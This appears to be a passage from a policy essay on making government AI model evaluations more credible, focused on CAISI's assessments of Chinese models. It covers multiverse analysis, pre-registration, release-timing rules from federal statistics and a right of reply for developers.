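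It matters who the third party is. NIST already has some experience of holding secret tests. In July 2026 another of its divisions began a program called AITE, which evaluates models on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Keeping the data secret protects the tests from contamination, but it won't reassure anyone who distrusts NIST. For CAISI's findings on Chinese models, a check by the institutes in Singapore or France would probably persuade more people than one by another part of the Commerce Department. Some readers may still never get a checker they trust, because China isn't a member of the Network and an evaluator in Beijing is unlikely to receive American hacking tests.

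### Results under several defensible choices

A third party that reruns the same test also repeats its contestable choices, so if CAISI's weights favour one model, an exact replication will too. Multiverse analysis addresses this by having the evaluator list the choices that competent people could have made differently, calculate the result for every combination and publish all the results.

CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release makes a good small example. V4 Pro was one of its main rivals, and CAISI published scores for both on eight benchmarks. Three choices affect the comparison:

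- whether to give equal weight to each of the four domains or to each of the eight benchmarks
- whether to include the cybersecurity benchmark, on which V4 Pro's score is an estimate
- whether to use GLM-5.2's mathematics scores with Z.ai's prompt or reduce them by 5%, the low end of the effect CAISI reported

Three choices with two options each make eight combinations. For each combination, the table shows GLM-5.2's lead over V4 Pro in percentage points, using simple averages instead of CAISI's statistical model.

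| Weights and benchmarks | With Z.ai's prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal domains, cybersecurity included | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| Equal domains, cybersecurity excluded | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Equal benchmarks, cybersecurity included | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Equal benchmarks, cybersecurity excluded | +0.6 | −1.5 |

GLM-5.2 leads in all four combinations with the prompt but in only one of the four without it, so the prompt matters more than either of the other choices. The most useful next test would be to run V4 Pro on the same contests with the same prompt, because GLM-5.2's lead with the prompt could disappear if the prompt helps V4 Pro just as much. All the differences are also small compared with the statistical errors on some benchmarks, so CAISI's "probably" seems about as strong as its evidence allows.

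Five positive results out of eight do not mean there is a 62.5% chance that GLM-5.2 is better, because the combinations reuse the same scores and the count depends on which choices are listed. An evaluator could even fill the list with options that favour one side. Evaluators should therefore give reasons for including each option and for leaving out the obvious alternatives, so that others can criticise the list.

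CAISI could do a much better version of this analysis than outsiders can. With the item-level scores, it could refit its statistical model for each combination, give every result a margin of error, and convert the results into months. It could do the same for V4 Pro's lag, which was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight on CAISI's. Readers would then see a range and the choices that produced it, even if some tasks had to stay secret.

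## Fixing the choices and the release in advance

An evaluator who publishes results under several defensible choices can still pick those choices after seeing which ones help. Pre-registration prevents this. The evaluator publishes a dated plan of the study's questions, methods and analysis before anyone knows the results, and readers later compare the report with it. Evaluators can still change a method or investigate a surprising result if they disclose doing so.

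Committing early matters because the more outcomes a study could report, the more likely at least one will show an effect by chance. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. If they name a single outcome beforehand, the risk stays at 5%.

### Heart trials before and after registration

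The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They chose trials costing more than $500,000 a year because researchers publish nearly all of those, so few failures go unreported.

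| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure their main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, almost the same rate as before registration.

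Registration may not have caused the whole drop. No earlier trial had registered in advance and every later one had, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of the many other things that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had taken a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that their design doesn't allow a causal claim. The 12 trials that found benefits on other outcomes are more persuasive than the before-and-after comparison, but they show only that researchers could have switched outcomes, not that earlier researchers did.

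A registered plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the report. *IatroBench* (2026), a pre-registered benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, makes this easy by including a table of its departures from the plan. The plan was to exclude empty answers and average the scores for each scenario. The researchers instead gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4 and ran the test on individual responses. Under the registered rules, five of the six models met the criterion for harmful omission and GPT-5.2 did not. The table also lists a registered check of the grading that the researchers never ran. Without the table, a reader would have had to find the original plan and compare it with the report to learn that GPT-5.2's result depended on a change of method.

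### Trials with AI models

Researchers who experiment on AI models can search for a convenient result much faster than doctors can. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that trying another set-up takes seconds and costs pennies, and that published work usually doesn't mention the failed attempts. Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could even have picked three models whose results seemed to confirm one another.

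Vaccaro's template for a plan therefore includes the exact model version, the full prompts, the grading model and the treatment of refusals. Researchers also state in it how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. That history matters for CAISI, which had tested several Chinese models before V4 Pro and knew roughly where they were weak.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) reports the most direct trial of pre-registration with AI. The trial concerned research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument. Under the protocol, researchers settle the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released.

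They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated (presumably none), and the other was how often the second of two ordinary days' meals had fewer calories (half the time). They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models and looked for cases in which a set-up moved the answer at least three percentage points in the wrong direction. In about 73% of those cases on each question, the same set-up did not do this on the next model. They registered the experiment in March 2026, after testing the first 14 models and before the other six came out. Seven set-ups had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on the first eligible model released after the registration.

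The protocol suits government evaluators, who know that another Chinese model will come out soon, but it would probably protect readers less well in government evaluations. Thomas and colleagues were blocking tricks that depended on the quirks of one model, and roughly a quarter of those tricks still carried over. Tasks that expose a lasting weakness of Chinese models, such as long agentic work, would count against the next model too.

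*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a more general protocol for AI evaluations. The evaluator sets goals, designs the tests and registers a dated plan before collecting data, then files a final report that explains every departure from the plan. The evaluator can make the plan public or lodge it with a trusted third party. Carro and colleagues also warn of "post-registration", which means registering a plan for a study that is already finished. Outside reviewers can discourage this by asking for changes before testing starts, since nobody can change a finished study. Registering a plan to test a model that hasn't come out yet prevents it altogether.

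*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) provides a useful record of its plan. The plan was frozen at 14:59 on October 3, 2026, with a hash and a log of every later change, and the paper identifies three training runs that took place before the freeze. The plan for *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of claims about AI capabilities, is dated before the paper's release as a preprint. That date is less informative, because a plan can be written before a paper is released but after the results are known.

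*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require pre-registration and proposes a mandate. In their checklist for reports on dangerous chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin and colleagues give full marks only if a report discloses whether the evaluators registered in advance how they would interpret the results. According to Carro and colleagues, UK AISI said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration to work faster while maintaining quality. CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration.

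### CAISI's commitment for V4 Pro

In its V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI wrote that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and had not selected benchmarks by their results. If so, it didn't run, say, 20 benchmarks and keep the nine on which the model scored worst. The timing gives this claim some indirect support. CAISI published its results a week after DeepSeek released the model, which left very little time to write a benchmark such as PortBench, though enough to choose among existing ones.

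The phrase "overall benchmark suite" in the commitment is also ambiguous. It could mean the nine benchmarks for which CAISI listed results or the 16 it used to produce its chart of capability over time.

The commitment also doesn't rule out choosing benchmarks based on the results of earlier Chinese models. CAISI used eight benchmarks in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. For V4 Pro, it dropped four of them and added five. One of the dropped benchmarks was MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge on which Kimi K2 Thinking had trailed GPT-5 by only half a percentage point. CAISI may have had a good reason to drop it, since all seven models in that evaluation scored between 85% and 91% and the test could barely separate them. Some of the additions also suited V4 Pro, which beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and on PUMaC 2024, the only new mathematics contest. But readers wouldn't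 have to guess why CAISI made each change if it published a dated plan with the reasons.

Many other decisions fall outside the commitment. After seeing the results, CAISI could still have set the domain weights, the rule for converting scores into months, the filter for the cost comparison, the list of benchmarks to leave out of that comparison, and the headline. A plan could easily have excluded PortBench in advance, since its partial credit was a known problem for the cost method. CAISI could not have predicted the technical problems on ARC-AGI-2, but it could have included a general rule for such failures in the plan.

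CAISI gave no date for its commitment and no link to a document. Readers therefore can't tell whether CAISI made it in January or only after the first results arrived, when it would have ruled out very little. A dated public page would show when CAISI made the commitment, and could include hashes in place of any tasks that have to stay secret.

### A plan for the next foreign model

The plan below is a hypothetical example for an American evaluator. It would fit on about a page. The exact numbers matter less than writing them down before the model comes out.

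| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model to test | The first open-weight model released after the plan's date by a developer outside the United States that reports at least 80% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Comparison models | The highest-scoring US model on public sale that day, the highest-scoring US open-weight model and the highest-scoring open-weight model from a third country, each with its name and its own score |
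| Tasks and weights | Two named benchmarks in each of five domains, one of them held out, with 20% of the weight for each domain. The same prompts, scaffold and token budget for every model. A second set of totals that leaves out each domain in turn |
| Lag | Months since the release of the first US model with at least the same total score, recalculated at both ends of the score's 95% interval |
| Cost | Spending on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved, at list prices on the release date without temporary discounts. A comparison with every tested model from any country whose total score is within 75 points |
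| Hijacking and jailbreaking | The share of 200 scenarios in which an attack succeeds within one try and within 25, with equal effort on tailored attacks for every model. Closed models with filters on and with filters off. A further 200 harmless requests to measure needless refusals |
| Political content | 300 factual questions about six governments, including the American one and that of the developer's country, with sourced answers written beforehand. The same languages for every model. Separate rates for false answers, missing key facts and refusals |
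| Exclusions | A run that reaches its budget counts as a failure. A run with a technical fault gets one repeat. If more than 5% of any model's runs on a benchmark still have faults, the evaluator drops that benchmark for every model |
| Departures | A list of every change, with the result under the original rule wherever possible |

The plan also fixes the wording of the headlines.

| Result | Headline |
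|---|---|
| The model scores clearly below the best US model | "[Model] performs about as well as US models released X to Y months earlier" |
| The two models' intervals overlap | "Tests find no clear difference between [model] and [best US model]" |
| The model scores clearly above the best US model | "[Model] outperforms every US model on public sale in these tests" |
| Any cost result | "[Model] costs less per solved task than N of M models of similar ability" |
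| Any security or political result | "[Model] failed X% of tests, [US model] failed Y% and [third-country model] failed Z%" |

### Disputes the plan would and wouldn't prevent

A plan like this would have prevented several arguments over CAISI's reports. The cost rule has a numerical threshold, so nobody could suspect CAISI of adjusting the filter until one American model remained. For V4 Pro, a margin of 75 points (about 1.5 times the odds of success) would have included GPT-5 in the cost comparison alongside GPT-5.4 mini, since CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5. The naming rule would have identified the American models behind the average in the Kimi K3 assessment. GLM-5.2 and its rivals would have received the same mathematics prompt. Hartford would have had an American open-weight model in every security comparison. Readers would have seen failure rates instead of "12 times"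 and "four times as many".

Registering a plan doesn't show which abilities matter most. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, makes the general point that pre-registration doesn't guarantee that researchers are measuring the right thing. An evaluator can also register a biased plan and then follow it exactly.

V4 Pro's published scores show how large the slant could be. Under simple averages with equal weight for each domain, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 20 points. If an American office had registered weights of 40% each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, with the other three domains sharing the rest, the gap would have been about 31 points. A Chinese office that registered 40% each for science and mathematics would have found a gap of about nine points. Both offices could publish their plans months ahead, follow them exactly and still announce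 very different results.

Registration still helps in that situation, because critics can object to the weights before anyone knows which side they will benefit. A complaint that 40% is too much for cybersecurity is more convincing when the critic hasn't yet seen the scores.

Evaluators could also agree on the measures with their critics. Before registering the plan, CAISI could ask Hartford to nominate open-weight models for comparison, DeepSeek to nominate programming contests, and the mainly Tsinghua-based team that tested 11 models for geopolitical bias to nominate political questions. If they couldn't agree on weights, CAISI could register both sets of weights and publish both totals. Critics who had helped choose the measures would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. Some would refuse to take part, so CAISI would need a deadline after which it went ahead without them.

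Questions about contested facts would remain difficult even then. A plan can require sourced answers about the Xinjiang detention camps, but committing to a plan early will not produce an agreed answer to whether Taiwan is a country, so it is better to leave that question out of a test of accuracy.

### Release rules from official statistics

A registered plan covers only the analysis, so officials can still delay an unfavorable report or promote a favorable one with slogans. American statistical agencies have worked under rules against this for decades. In 1971 the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it described unemployment figures when they were released. Congress responded with monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the White House budget office issued Statistical Policy Directive 3.

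The revised text, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), applies to the most important economic figures. There are now 36 of these, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Agencies must announce a year's release dates in advance and normally have 22 working days after the end of a month or quarter to publish its figures. They must also announce a change of method at least three reports before it affects a monthly or quarterly series. The president sees the figures early. Other officials must wait 30 minutes after publication before commenting; the wait was an hour until the budget office shortened it in 2024.

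The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 4* (2008) extends similar principles to other federal statistics. The agency that produces the figures has sole control over the timing and writes the press release, which must describe the data without promoting a policy. Officials in the agency's department may check the draft release only for policy pronouncements, and political officials may publish their own statements separately. Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics also calls for announcing release dates in advance and keeping ministers' statements separate from the figures.

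None of this binds CAISI. Directive 4 covers only agencies whose main work is statistical, and it defines that work as describing groups, usually without identifying individual people or organisations. CAISI, by contrast, reports on named companies' models. Two people who commented on the draft wanted the rules to cover statistics from every federal agency, but the budget office declined. The Department of Commerce's *DAO 216-19* (2012) applies both directives to the department's own statistical agencies, so the Commerce Secretary could order CAISI, which is also part of the department, to follow similar rules.

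CAISI can't announce dates a year ahead because it doesn't know when developers will release their models. It could instead promise to publish its results, whatever they are, within 30 days of the release of any model that meets its plan's conditions. It has already worked that fast, taking a week each for V4 Pro and, jointly with UK AISI, Kimi K3. A fixed deadline would also make a missing report easy to notice, which would have been useful during the reported halt of June 2026.

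Under the press-release rule, NIST would have published its first DeepSeek findings without Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement above them, but Lutnick could have issued the same statement on another page. A waiting period would have given journalists time to read the findings before he commented. COPAFS, an association of statistical organisations, argued in its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that the wait had become more important because officials can now reach the public without going through the press. Thirty minutes may be enough for an unemployment rate, but a 20-page report on a model's security probably needs a day.

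Officials have broken these rules. At 8:20 on a Thursday evening in January 2026, President Trump posted a graph containing unpublished employment figures, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was due to publish them at 8:30 the next morning. The White House called the matter a "fake controversy", Fortune (2026) reported. The bureau itself released inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024 and still needed better safeguards, according to an inspector general's finding described in Revell (2026), *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*. People could identify both breaches because the data had an official release time. CAISI evaluations have none, so if an official hints at the results of one, nobody can say whether the hint came too early.

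### A right of reply

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro contains no comment from DeepSeek. Developers often know things about their models that outsiders don't. For example, Z.ai's mathematics prompt raised GLM-5.2's scores by several points. A developer who saw a draft evaluation might spot a wrong setting, an outdated price or a token limit that stopped its model halfway through a task.

A workable rule would give the developers of all the models in a report, including American ones, five working days to respond to the draft. The evaluator would correct clear mistakes and list the corrections. If a developer disagreed with a debatable choice, the evaluator would keep it and print the objection, perhaps up to 500 words, beside the finding. The evaluator would publish on schedule even if a developer didn't respond. Evaluators would have to remove working exploits and private tasks from the drafts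 before sharing them, and readers would have to consider developers' commercial interests when reading their objections.

The right would also correct an imbalance. CAISI has testing agreements with American developers, so they can raise problems in private, while a Chinese company may first learn of a finding from the news.

### Speed and gaming

Detailed plans take time to write and review, and developers won't wait for them. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers recommended pre-registration overall but said it could add stress and lengthen projects. If CAISI had sent out a plan for comment only after DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a month of review would have made the time from release to publication about five times as long.

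A standing plan avoids most of that delay. Outsiders could review it twice a year, and CAISI would apply the current version to each eligible model as it appeared. Benchmarks grow too easy within months, so CAISI would still have to replace some of them between reviews. It could borrow a rule from Directive 4, which requires an agency to describe the effect of a new method in the first report that uses it. Under that rule, CAISI would have published a score for GLM-5.2 on the old set of tasks as well as the new one.

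Evaluators also need to be able to act on findings the plan didn't anticipate. If a model is alarmingly good at a kind of attack the plan didn't cover, CAISI should warn people at once and label the finding as exploratory. The statistical rules similarly let an agency bypass the normal procedure for urgent health or safety information, but the agency has to report this to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days.

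Publishing the plan also lets developers know what to train for. It does no harm if a company learns that cybersecurity counts for a fifth of the total and builds a model that is better at finding and fixing security flaws in general. But training on the test questions does a lot of harm, so the plan should name the domains and weights while keeping enough of the tasks secret. Political questions are especially easy to game because a developer can teach a model 300 correct answers without changing the rest of its behaviour. The evaluator would need a large secret bank of questions and a fresh random sample for each report.

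Developers could use the conditions for testing to avoid a test. Under the example plan, a company could do this by reporting 79% on SWE-bench Verified, or by reporting no score. CAISI should therefore remain free to test any other model, as long as it labels those tests as unplanned and explains why it chose the model.
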